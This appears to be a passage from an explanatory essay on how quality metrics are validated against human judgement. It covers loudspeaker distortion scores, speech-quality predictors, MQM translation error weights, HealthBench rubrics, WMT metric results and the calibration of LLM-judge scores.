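Tan, Moore and Zacharov (2003), of Cambridge University and Nokia, ran a much more careful study, *The Effect of Nonlinear Distortion on the Perceived Quality*. They used a computer to distort two recordings, 3.1 seconds of speech and 7.3 seconds of jazz for piano, bass and drums. They applied five amounts each of five kinds of clipping: hard or soft clipping, on one side of the wave or both, and centre clipping, which silences the quietest part of the wave. They also raised the signal to seven different powers, which distorts it at every level. This made 32 conditions, all adjusted to about the same loudness.

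Ten listeners with normal hearing rated every condition from 1 ("very distorted") to 10 ("clean, completely undistorted"). They first heard examples of both ends of the scale. Each listener did the whole test twice, on different days. The average ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.988 for speech and 0.985 for jazz. Individual listeners' ratings also correlated closely with the group average, at 0.91 to 0.98 for speech and 0.94 to 0.98 for jazz. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the group average includes the listener's own ratings and because the conditions ranged from nearly inaudible to extreme distortion. But they do show that the ratings were stable enough to test a metric against.

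Hard clipping on both sides for 10% of the time lowered the average rating to 3.5 for speech and 3.1 for jazz. Soft clipping, which bends the wave gently, had little effect, and this fits the account of corners in the waveform.

Centre clipping also had little effect, which seems to contradict Voishvillo's test, but Voishvillo may have clipped more of the signal. Tan and colleagues silenced, at most, everything below 10% of the signal's root-mean-square level, a kind of average. Voishvillo silenced everything below 5% of the maximum. If the average level of his recording was a fifth of its maximum, his limit was 25% of the average.

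### A score from ten tones

Tan and colleagues wanted a measurement that would predict these ratings. They chose a test signal of ten tones, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 50 to 15,000 hertz, so that each tone has about 1.9 times the frequency of the one before. They passed it through each distorting system and calculated a distortion score, DS, as follows:

1. Line up the output with the input in time, and cut both into frames of 30 milliseconds.
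2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, and scale the output so that its main peaks match those of the input.
3. Divide the spectrum into bands as wide as the ear's own filters, and find the level of each band in decibels.
4. Add up the differences between output and input across the bands, ignoring their signs, and average the totals over all frames.

Measuring each band's level in decibels roughly allows for masking. Distortion with 1% of the power of a test tone in the same band raises that band's level by only 0.04 decibels, but the same amount of distortion in a nearly empty band can raise that band's level by many decibels. DS needs no weights for the order of each distortion product because it depends on the band each product falls in.

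A high DS should go with a low rating, so a good result is a correlation close to −1.

| Distortions | Listeners | Conditions | Correlation for speech | Correlation for jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, whole signal | 10 | 32 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| Artificial, mostly in one frequency band | 11 | 57 | −0.87 | −0.80 |
| Artificial, tested alongside transducers | 9 | 12 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| Real transducers | 9 | 30 | −0.60 | −0.67 |

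The first two rows are partly a result of fitting, because Tan and colleagues tried signals of 5 to 60 tones and several sets of starting phases, and kept the versions that agreed best with these same ratings. The transducers were a fairer test. They were small loudspeakers of the kind used in phones, mounted in 15 different ways and driven both below their rated power and well above it. DS predicted listeners' ratings of the transducers much less well, even though it still closely matched the same listeners' ratings of artificial distortions.

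Inconsistent listeners probably explain little of the drop, since the two sessions still agreed at 0.94 for speech and 0.91 for jazz. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of real distortions. Their artificial distortions each followed a fixed curve, while a moving loudspeaker cone distorts differently at different frequencies and carries over some of its earlier motion. Testing it with ten steady tones can't show how it will behave on every drum hit or consonant. Real transducers also have an uneven frequency response. The researchers filtered the recordings to correct this, but only approximately, and DS counts any remaining difference in level as distortion.

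### From fixed weights to models of hearing

In 2004 the same group dropped the test signal and compared the speech or music itself before and after distortion. Voishvillo describes the resulting measure, Rnonlin. A computer passes both versions through 40 filters that imitate those of the inner ear. For each filter and each 30-millisecond frame, it calculates how closely the shapes of the two waveforms match, with 1 for a perfect match. It then combines the matches using a weight for each filter and averages over time. In an experiment with music that again included real transducers, Rnonlin's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92, compared with about 0.6 for DS. Moore (2020), in *Computational models for predicting sound quality*, explains that a model of nonlinear distortion has to follow the detailed waveform in each filter, which a spectrum doesn't show.

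But the improvement did not carry over automatically to new equipment. Olsen, Agerkvist and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling the Perceptual Components of Loudspeaker Distortion*, tried Rnonlin on a range of other loudspeakers and signals and found that it correlated poorly with listeners' ratings. An extra normalisation step improved the correlation substantially. They added that step after investigating the failure, so it needs testing on another set of loudspeakers.

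PEAQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality), the method in the ITU's standard for objective measurement, models the ear's response to the original and the processed sound, extracts several measures of the difference, and uses a small neural network to turn them into a predicted grade. Voishvillo reports very good agreement with expert listeners for six codecs (systems that compress audio). He doubts that engineers could apply PEAQ directly to loudspeakers, because codecs, unlike loudspeakers, mainly add rounding noise and have a nearly flat frequency response.

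### Predictors trained on ratings

The latest audio metrics are neural networks trained on listeners' ratings, much as COMET and MetricX are trained on human ratings of translations. The network predicts a recording's mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that listeners would give it. Many of these predictors don't need the undistorted original, so they can score synthetic speech that has none.

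Trained predictors can work well on new material that resembles their training data. *Enhanced Generative Machine Listener* (2025) reports correlations above 0.92 for a predictor that outperformed PEAQ across eight test sets, including codecs absent from its training data. Predictors tend to do worse when the material differs more. In *ProxyMOS* (2026), one predictor's rank correlation with listeners fell from 0.77 on natural speech cleaned up by software to 0.47 on synthetic Russian speech.

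Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested how well six predictors could judge whether one speech-cleaning system is better than another, worse, or about the same, which is the question developers face. On a set of 23 systems, the best predictor agreed with listeners on 77% of pairs. On a set of five systems, which processed real conversations in echoing rooms, the best managed 66%. UTMOS, whose developers had trained it mainly on synthetic speech, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the first set and 0.20 on the second. Five systems make only ten pairs, so the exact figures for the second set are unreliable, but the drop in UTMOS's correlation is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

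They then fine-tuned five predictors on 300 rated samples from the five-system set. In one version, the samples included the systems and speakers under comparison. In the other, they included none of those speakers and none of those systems except the unprocessed recordings, which counted as a system.

| Predictor | Correct pairs before fine-tuning | After, familiar systems and speakers | After, new systems and speakers |
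|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 66% | 98% | 86% |
| UniVERSA-Ext | 62% | 97% | 81% |
| Distill-MOS | 49% | 99% | 44% |
| NISQA | 41% | 86% | 40% |
| UTMOS | 9% | 88% | 64% |

After fine-tuning, Distill-MOS had the best result on familiar systems but did slightly worse than before on new ones. A developer who tested only on familiar systems would have thought the problem was solved. On the larger set, fine-tuning on 1,000 samples helped less and the gap between familiar and new systems was small, so the risk of being misled this way depends on the material as well as the predictor.

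The clearest failure involves a different kind of fault, incorrect pitch accents. Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, had 15 native speakers of Japanese rate the naturalness of recordings on a five-point scale, and ran six predictors on the same recordings. Light clipping lowered the average human rating from 3.49 to 1.73, and the average from UTMOS, one of the predictors, fell from 3.35 to 1.90. The researchers also reversed the pitch accents in most phrases of synthetic speech. In Japanese, a wrong accent can change a word's meaning. The human average fell from 4.00 to 2.16, but no predictor's average moved by more than 0.1. This may be partly because none of the six had trained on Japanese speech, but Takagi and colleagues point out that developers use such predictors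 to evaluate speech in many languages.

### What the test material leaves out

A metric can weight its components correctly and still give wrong results. Suppose n²/4 measured exactly how much worse a ninth harmonic sounds than a second. It could still misrank two loudspeakers if most of the distortion people hear from them is intermodulation that their harmonics don't predict. Better weights wouldn't help, because the harmonic measurements lack the necessary information.

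The same could happen with a score for translations. Suppose a developer has people rate single sentences and learns accurately how much they mind a wrong word or a clumsy phrase. In a long contract, the most serious fault may be that the translation uses two different words for the same legal term. Each sentence is acceptable alone, so refitting the score to ratings of single sentences would not give that fault a weight. The developer would need ratings of whole documents.

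Random splits of the data won't reveal such gaps, since the test half has the same omissions as the training half. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Unseen but not Unknown*, propose a stricter check. They train a predictor on nine sets of rated speech, then retrain it nine times, leaving out a different set each time, and measure how much worse it does on the omitted set. A large pretrained model had a correlation of 0.81 on telephone calls it had never trained on, compared with 0.83 when it trained only on telephone calls. The performance of a smaller model, NISQA, dropped most on a set of neural codecs, whose distortions were unlike those in the other eight sets.

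A hidden test set can only test for faults that somebody has already collected. Takagi and colleagues found that the score was insensitive to accents by deliberately introducing accent errors and checking whether the score changed. This method requires someone who knows the use well enough to suspect what is missing, which for Japanese speech meant asking native speakers.

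## Weighted error scores for AI outputs

The closest counterpart to order-squared weighting is a score that sums the weights given to each fault in an output. Translation researchers use one called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which grew out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. People usually list the faults, so MQM is not itself an automated metric. But developers train and test automated metrics on MQM scores, and language models can now try to list the faults too.

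### How MQM scores a translation

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out a version for general use and had professional translators apply it to the output of leading translation systems. Each translator worked through a document one segment at a time, where a segment is one or more sentences:

1. Read the original and the translation, taking the rest of the document into account.
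2. Highlight every error in the segment, up to a maximum of five. If there are more, highlight the five most severe.
3. Give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a subcategory, such as mistranslation or grammar.
4. Give each error a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't mislead. A neutral mark records a personal preference.
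5. If the segment is too garbled for separate errors to be identified, mark all of it as "non-translation" instead.

A formula then turns the marks into a score.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over three translators, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). A system's score is the average of its segment scores.

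Suppose a notice reads "The clinic closes at noon on Fridays". Translation A conveys this but has four minor errors: a misspelling, a wrong preposition and two clumsy phrases. Translation B is fluent but tells patients that the clinic opens at noon, which is one major error. A has more errors, but if a minor error has a weight of 1 and a major error has a weight of 5, A scores 4 and B scores 5, so B is worse. As with amplifiers P and Q, the ranking depends on the weights. A and B would tie if a major error had a weight of 4.

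The weights also keep trivial errors from dominating the score. In the English-to-German data, punctuation accounted for 20% of all errors but less than 2% of the machine systems' penalty points. Mistranslations were 33% of the errors and 53% of the points.

### Where the weights came from

Shorter fitted weights to people's judgements, whereas Freitag and colleagues chose theirs by testing how they affected the ranking of systems. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each weight, they resampled the data to see how stable the ranking was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems.

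They chose the other weights by reasoning. Minor punctuation errors got 0.1 because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. Non-translation got 25 because that equals the weight of five major errors, the worst score a segment could otherwise receive.

A stable ranking suggests that a metric is reliable, but not that it is valid. A ranking of the systems by average sentence length would probably be stable too, but it would be a poor measure of quality. Other versions of MQM use different weights. The standard that Freitag and colleagues adapted recommended 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM scoring, gives default weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and severe errors. The usual method is still to add up errors weighted mainly by severity. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) keeps this method but lets raters correct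 an existing list of errors.

The exact weight may matter little for ranking whole systems. Freitag and colleagues scored ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, eight by machines and two by people. Recalculating from their published averages with a weight of 1 for major errors, instead of 5, reverses at most about four of the 45 pairs, all with similar scores. The ten sets had almost the same penalty for minor errors, between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment, so the major errors determined the order at either weight. Unlike the comparison of amplifiers P and Q, this ranking involved no trade-off between mild and serious faults, but a comparison of two individual sentences easily can, as the clinic example shows.

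### Professional translators and crowd workers

The translations came from a 2020 contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. For Chinese to English, the organisers had asked crowd workers to rate each output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference translation. MQM produced a very different ranking.

| Chinese-to-English translations | MQM score (lower is better) | MQM rank | Rank by professionals' overall ratings | Rank by WMT crowd |
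|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 3.43 | 1 | 1 | not rated |
| Human B | 3.62 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| VolcTrans | 5.03 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| WeChat | 5.13 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tencent | 5.19 | 5 | 5= | 4 |
| OPPO | 5.20 | 6 | 5= | 7 |
| THUNLP | 5.34 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepMind | 5.41 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| DiDi | 5.48 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Online-B | 5.85 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The crowd ranked a professional human translation last of nine, below every machine. The crowd's ranking agrees with MQM's on only 18 of the 36 pairs they share, which is what chance would produce. The English-to-German results, where researchers and translators had done the original rating, contain a similar reversal. A human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could came last of ten in the contest but third under MQM, again ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations,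 which are easier to check.

The error weights had little effect on the new order, which depended more on who did the rating than on whether they listed errors. A separate group of six professional translators gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6 without listing any errors. Their ranking, in the fourth column, matches MQM's except for one tie. When crowd workers used the same scale, they put a machine, THUNLP, first and Human B seventh.

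The method may matter more for individual segments, where the MQM scores and the professionals' overall ratings order only about three-quarters of pairs the same way (a Kendall correlation of about 0.5). Different people produced the two sets of scores, so some of the disagreement is between translators rather than methods.

### Points for medical advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies a similar idea to medical advice. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians write a rubric for each conversation, listing what an answer should or shouldn't contain, and give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two criteria from different questions. One awards 7 points for stating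 that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and the other deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

An LLM judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

score = sum of points for the criteria met / largest possible sum

Agnoli and colleagues used this method to score 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The typical rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did much better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), so most of the lost points were for leaving things out.

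Unlike MQM, these rubrics can reward merits as well as penalise faults, and subject experts set their weights. But the experts weight each criterion separately. A physician who gives one criterion 7 points and another 3 may not have considered whether an answer that meets only the first is better than one that meets only the second. The points also may not add up to a fair assessment of the whole answer.

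Tests of the grader have mostly measured its agreement with physicians on individual criteria. The usual measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. A perfect grader would score 1, and random 50/50 guessing would score about 0.5 at best. On 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports almost the same result for a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672.

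The graders did well in both tests, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the tests used HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. In the rubrics that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* also found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria, so changing the grader shifts some parts of the score more than others, and subtracting a constant won't correct the difference.

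Graders can also agree with physicians less than physicians agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested English-language graders on 52 of the original cases and found macro-F1 scores of about 0.67, below the 0.728 between the physicians. On a Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026), the judge model scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, over 82,500 decisions. A grader's score evidently depends on the criteria and on the physicians.

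Disagreements about individual criteria can also add up to large differences in the final score. In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria when the wording was identical, yet their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, nearly a quarter of the available points.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

Writing thousands of rubrics by hand is expensive, so some researchers now derive them from preferences. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers where the preferred one is known. A large language model analyses both answers on whichever dimensions are relevant, such as logic or safety, and must quote the passages that support its analysis. It then writes a short rubric that explains the preference. The researchers keep the rubric only if a model that follows it picks the preferred answer. They then train a smaller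 model on 3,000 of these examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

This is closer to what Shorter did, because the criteria have to reproduce known preferences. Using these rubrics, a judge model with 8 billion parameters and no extra training picked the preferred answer 85.8% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The best earlier rubric-based system with results on all three scored 83.5%, using a judge four times as large.

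Liu and colleagues also tested how much individual criteria mattered in an older set of rubrics, most of which had at least seven. Deleting some criteria at random and retraining the judge lowered its accuracy from 95.65% by at most 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. Redundancy matters for any score that adds points, because two criteria that describe the same fault will penalise it twice.

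Their own rubrics avoid the problem because they have no points to add up. The judge model reads the criteria, weighs them internally and chooses an answer. The rubric generator is given both answers before it writes the criteria, so each pair has its own. This is fine for choosing between two answers but doesn't provide a fixed scale for comparing hundreds.

### Metrics trained on ratings

Each year, WMT compares automated metrics, including trained ones such as COMET and MetricX, with human judgement. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs. In the next table, the system-level figure measures how well a metric ranks whole translation systems, and is higher when the metric's scores separate each pair of systems with about the same statistical confidence as the human scores. The segment-level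 figure measures how often the metric correctly orders different translations of the same passage, counting ties. Both figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge that reasons and sees a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
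| chrF | Overlap of characters with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap of words with a reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The trained metrics did worse than BLEU, which is more than twenty years old. This surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had done well in recent years. The organisers had chosen harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages, so the texts differed more from the metrics' training data. Some of the translation systems had also probably been tuned to score well on trained metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and MetricX-25 to 0.756, while BLEU stayed at 0.769. This removes most of BLEU's lead but gives the trained metrics no advantage.

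The overlap metrics also have a weakness, because they depend on a good reference. Their system-level figures were about 0.15 lower in three language pairs with poor references than in five with excellent ones. Weights learned from earlier ratings therefore did not transfer reliably to the new material, while the performance of a fixed rule was limited by the quality of its reference.

The judges in the table are models from 2025, and cheaper ones may already work well enough. The report on the 2026 round, which *Hy-MT3* cites, is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can produce a score, a list of MQM errors and suggested corrections in one step, and rank systems better than earlier trained metrics. WMT (2026) also asks entrants to locate each error and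 label it minor or major. Automated systems were still much worse than people at this in the 2025 round.

### When penalties don't add up

The second assumption behind an order-weighted score was that the weighted effects of faults add together. Keith Howard's listening cast some doubt on this for harmonics, and there are more reasons to doubt it for text.

A single error can ruin an answer and still leave it with a higher score than a safe but less complete one. Suppose the positive criteria in a HealthBench rubric are worth 40 points in total. One answer meets all of them but loses 8 points for recommending the double dose of warfarin, so it scores 32 out of 40, or 80%. Another is safe but leaves out two useful pieces of advice worth 5 points each, so it scores 75%. Even the largest penalty the rubric allows, −10, would only produce a tie.

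In practice, the penalty often doesn't apply because nobody wrote a criterion for the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted one clinical error into each of many otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The most common result was no change in the score, including in one example where the error was a dose a hundred times too high. If a tie counts as half a success, HealthBench's rubrics ranked the original above the damaged version 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

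Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, though reviewers agreed that such errors matter. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were free of errors, and errors models make naturally may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. But rubrics on two other medical benchmarks had the same weakness.

Translation metrics also miss very bad translations. In the 2025 WMT data, some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for example by writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second annotator had an F1 score of 86%, while GPT-4.1 scored 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%, even with the most favourable cut-off for each metric. For Estonian and Russian, where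 such mix-ups were not the main problem, the second annotator scored only slightly above or below GPT-4.1.

Repeated errors are also difficult to add, because the harm done by each repetition can vary. If a translator uses the wrong word for "tenant" in ten segments of a contract, MQM records ten errors. A reader might be misled the first time and then work out what the word means, which would make ten times the penalty too much. But the repetition might instead convince the reader that the wrong meaning is correct. A rubric has the opposite fault, because a criterion such as "recommends an unsafe dose" applies once, however many unsafe doses the answer contains.

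Adding a separate penalty for each part of an answer can also miss dangers that come from the combination. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin is a reasonable suggestion for some patients but can cause severe birth defects. If a chatbot recommends it without asking whether the patient is pregnant, an acceptable suggestion and what would often be a small omission are dangerous together.

Other faults come with improvements that partly offset them. In both language pairs that Freitag and colleagues studied, human translators lost more points than machines for adding material that wasn't in the original. From Chinese to English, humans lost 0.110 points per segment and machines lost 0.025. The researchers suggest that people sometimes give up a little accuracy for fluency. If the added words make a passage clearer, MQM penalises a change that improved the translation.

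Finally, scores based only on errors don't reward merit. The best possible MQM score is zero, so a flat translation of a poem scores the same as a brilliant one if neither contains an error. Rubrics can award points for good qualities, but only those their writers anticipated.

Addition still works reasonably well for some purposes. MQM's simple sum ranked whole systems almost exactly as professional translators' overall ratings did. That agreement is weak evidence for additivity because major errors alone would have given almost the same ranking. Addition is riskiest when the score is used to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.

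### Caps, vetoes and learned scores

Supporters of weighted scores can argue for modifying them instead of giving them up. The formula can cap how much repeated errors count, and it can give any answer with a fatal error a score of zero. Alternatively, a model can learn from ratings how errors interact.

MQM already caps errors at five per segment. The cap is easy to understand and stops long segments from dominating the average. However, a segment with five major errors and one with eight receive the same score, unless the annotator decides that the second is too garbled to analyse.

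A veto would fix the warfarin example and is easy to explain, but somebody must define which errors are fatal. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level for such errors, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because the definition often depends on how the text will be used, and they expected annotators to disagree about it. A veto also makes the whole score depend on a single detection. Farrow and colleagues checked each claim against web searches in 380 pairs of original and altered answers that the rubric had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a veto based on this check would still reject more than half of the originals, and a developer could not tell from the scores which of them deserved it.

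Adding criteria for known types of error has a similar drawback. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for fabricated evidence, the grader caught 91% of the fabrications, but it also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

Learned interactions are the most flexible fix but the hardest to inspect. With 20 types of error, a simple sum needs 20 weights. Allowing each pair of types to interact adds 190 more, and estimating those would take many more ratings because most pairs rarely occur together. A neural network such as MetricX can learn interactions without listing them, but then nobody can look up how much a mistranslation lowers the score or why one output scored lower than another. The 2025 WMT results also show that giving up this transparency doesn't guarantee better agreement with people.

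In 2025, WMT had annotators for 14 of its 16 language pairs mark each error as minor or major, as in MQM, but then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. They can give a low score because of one error or a high score despite ten small ones, and the marked errors partly explain the score. The models in *CompactQE* likewise produce both a score and a list of errors. But nothing guarantees that the score follows from the list. With MQM, by contrast, a critic who thinks a major error should count ten times as much as a minor one can change the weight and recalculate every result from the published annotations.

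## Agreement, calibration and correction

Developers who report that a metric "tracks human judgement" may mean any of three things. The metric may rank outputs in the same order as a human panel. Its scores may have a high Pearson correlation with the panel's ratings, so that the two rise together in roughly a straight line. Or its scores may match the panel's ratings, so that a 7 from the metric means the panel would give about a 7. Only the third allows a developer to report that, say, 60% of a chatbot's answers are good enough to use.

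### How a perfect ranking gives the wrong pass rate

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a paralegal scoring AI-drafted summaries of legal cases. A score of 7 or more means usable without edits. The paralegal gives five summaries scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The next table compares this judge, labelled A, with two more invented judges.

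| | Scores for the five summaries | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Average | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | | | 7.0 | 60% |
| Judge A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| Judge B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 3.8 | 20% |
| Judge C | 6, 5, 7, 9, 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 60% |

Judge A has perfect correlations but rates none of the summaries as usable. Judge C puts two pairs in the wrong order but gets the pass rate right. A is better for picking the best summary, and C is better for estimating how many need editing.

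Shorter's work on amplifiers supports only the first kind of claim. His weighted figures put six systems in the listeners' order, but they don't show what a weighted 3% sounds like. Wigan's result is stronger in one respect, because clipped tones that his listeners found equally unpleasant received nearly equal scores. Any chart that converts scores into ratings depends on this, since it can list only one rating for each score. However, Wigan's listeners compared sounds without rating them, so he could say that a score of 40 was worse than a score of 20 but not how much worse.

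### Choosing an exponent from six systems

Shorter chose n²/4 because it matched his six systems, and the more weightings an engineer tries, the more likely one is to fit by luck. Luck alone is a poor explanation for the whole match, because six systems can be ranked in 720 ways. But the unweighted figure had misplaced only one system, so a new weighting only had to move that system past two others and keep the rest in order. A range of exponents would probably have done this, so the data support a weight steeper than n/2 more strongly than they support exactly the square.

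Keith Howard's informal listening for Stereophile is the closest thing to a test on new material. He reports that Shorter's weighting "didn't correlate well" with how annoying he found different patterns of harmonics, and that the GedLee metric was a much better guide. The result comes from only one listener, but it is a reason to doubt that weighting by order squared works in general.

For a proper held-out test, engineers would have to fix the exponent, the highest harmonic, the threshold and the method of adding harmonics before anyone listened. They would need new amplifiers, new listeners and new music. They should include amplifiers that n/2, n²/4 and n³/8 rank differently, because amplifiers that all three formulas rank the same way can't help engineers choose between them. They would also have to publish the results for every formula they tried.

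The test would also need enough amplifiers. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on five language models and reports a rank correlation of 0.60. With five models, chance would produce a correlation that strong 28% of the time. A correlation of 0.60 would need about 12 models to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Small samples of outputs cause the same problem when developers check a judge against people. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples and calculates how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. It sends human raters the sample on which that agreement is closest to its value for the full set. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in the judge's estimated agreement with people by 18.7% compared with using a single random sample. The method assumes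 that a sample that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models will also misrepresent its agreement with people.

### Thirty-three judges and one pass rate

Lyu and Thompson's main study shows how much ranking and pass rates can differ. American workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation gave 45,796 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups, built on models from six families, with 4,501 of those ratings.

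All 33 did better than chance at ordering pairs of responses. The best agreed with the workers on 65.8% of pairs, counting a tie as half. That isn't much better than the 64.3% from a simple model that Lyu and Thompson trained on word frequencies.

The pass rates were much further apart. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly everything the same score, accepted 97.9%. Opus and one fine-tuned judge ordered pairs about equally well (59.5% and 59.6%), but their average scores differed by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

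Closely matching the workers' average score wasn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points higher, but it accepted 78.4% of responses because so many of its scores were bunched near the cut-off of 7.

Only one worker rated each response, so nobody can tell whether the worker or the judge was wrong in a given case. Random disagreement among workers would make the judges look worse at ordering pairs, but it wouldn't explain why 29 of the 33 judges gave lower average scores than the workers.

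Improving the ranking can even make the levels worse. One version of the fine-tuned judge scored each response separately, while another saw some graded examples and scored all the responses to a task together. The second version ordered more pairs correctly (65.8% instead of 59.6%), but its average score for each task correlated less with the workers' average (0.096 instead of 0.215). Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern on a separate set of tasks and workers, using criteria they had fixed in advance. This is probably because a judge that sees the responses together mostly ranks them against each other, so its scores contain less information about whether the whole set is good.

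A developer should therefore choose the judge that most accurately estimates the quantity they plan to report. Lyu and Thompson split the test tasks in half 1,000 times, chose a judge on one half and checked it on the other. The judge that ordered pairs best got the pass rate wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the judge with the most accurate pass rate instead reduced that error to 5.8 points and lowered the share of pairs in the right order by only 1.8 points.

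### Mapping scores to ratings

The usual remedy is to leave the judge as it is and convert its scores to human ratings, using a rule fitted to a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have scored. The simplest rule is a straight line. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can rise by any amount at each step but never gives a higher score a lower rating. Quantile matching converts each judge score to the human rating at the same percentile. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, and 60% of the human ratings are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3.

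Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 conversion methods on five datasets with five-point scales. They favour a version of quantile matching that updates after each new human rating. It reduced the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches with the human rating from about 42% to 55%. Some methods also brought a small judge, GPT-OSS-20b, close to the much larger GPT-5.

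The gains from calibration didn't extend to ranking. The median rank correlation with human judgement was 0.494 both before and after. A rule that never lowers the rating as the score rises can't reverse the order of two outputs, so a developer whose judge scores worse answers higher needs a different remedy.

A few hundred ratings seem to be enough when the task is uniform. Stopping after 200 ratings left the typical method only 5–6% worse than its best result. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found in 2026 tests that straight-line rescaling fitted to fewer than about 40 ratings was unreliable on new items. But on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric, no method that Subasic and colleagues tried reached their target, however many ratings it used. HealthBench's rubrics also differ from one conversation to the next, so a single conversion rule may work poorly there too.

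Changing the order requires more information than the score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, add features of the answer, such as its length. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge each have an underlying score for an answer, related as follows:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features

Bridge estimates β and γ from human ratings and then solves for the human score. It also estimates the cut-offs between adjacent ratings to produce a probability for each possible rating. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it with six judges and between 20 and 320 human ratings. It predicted people's ratings more accurately than the raw judges did, even without any features.

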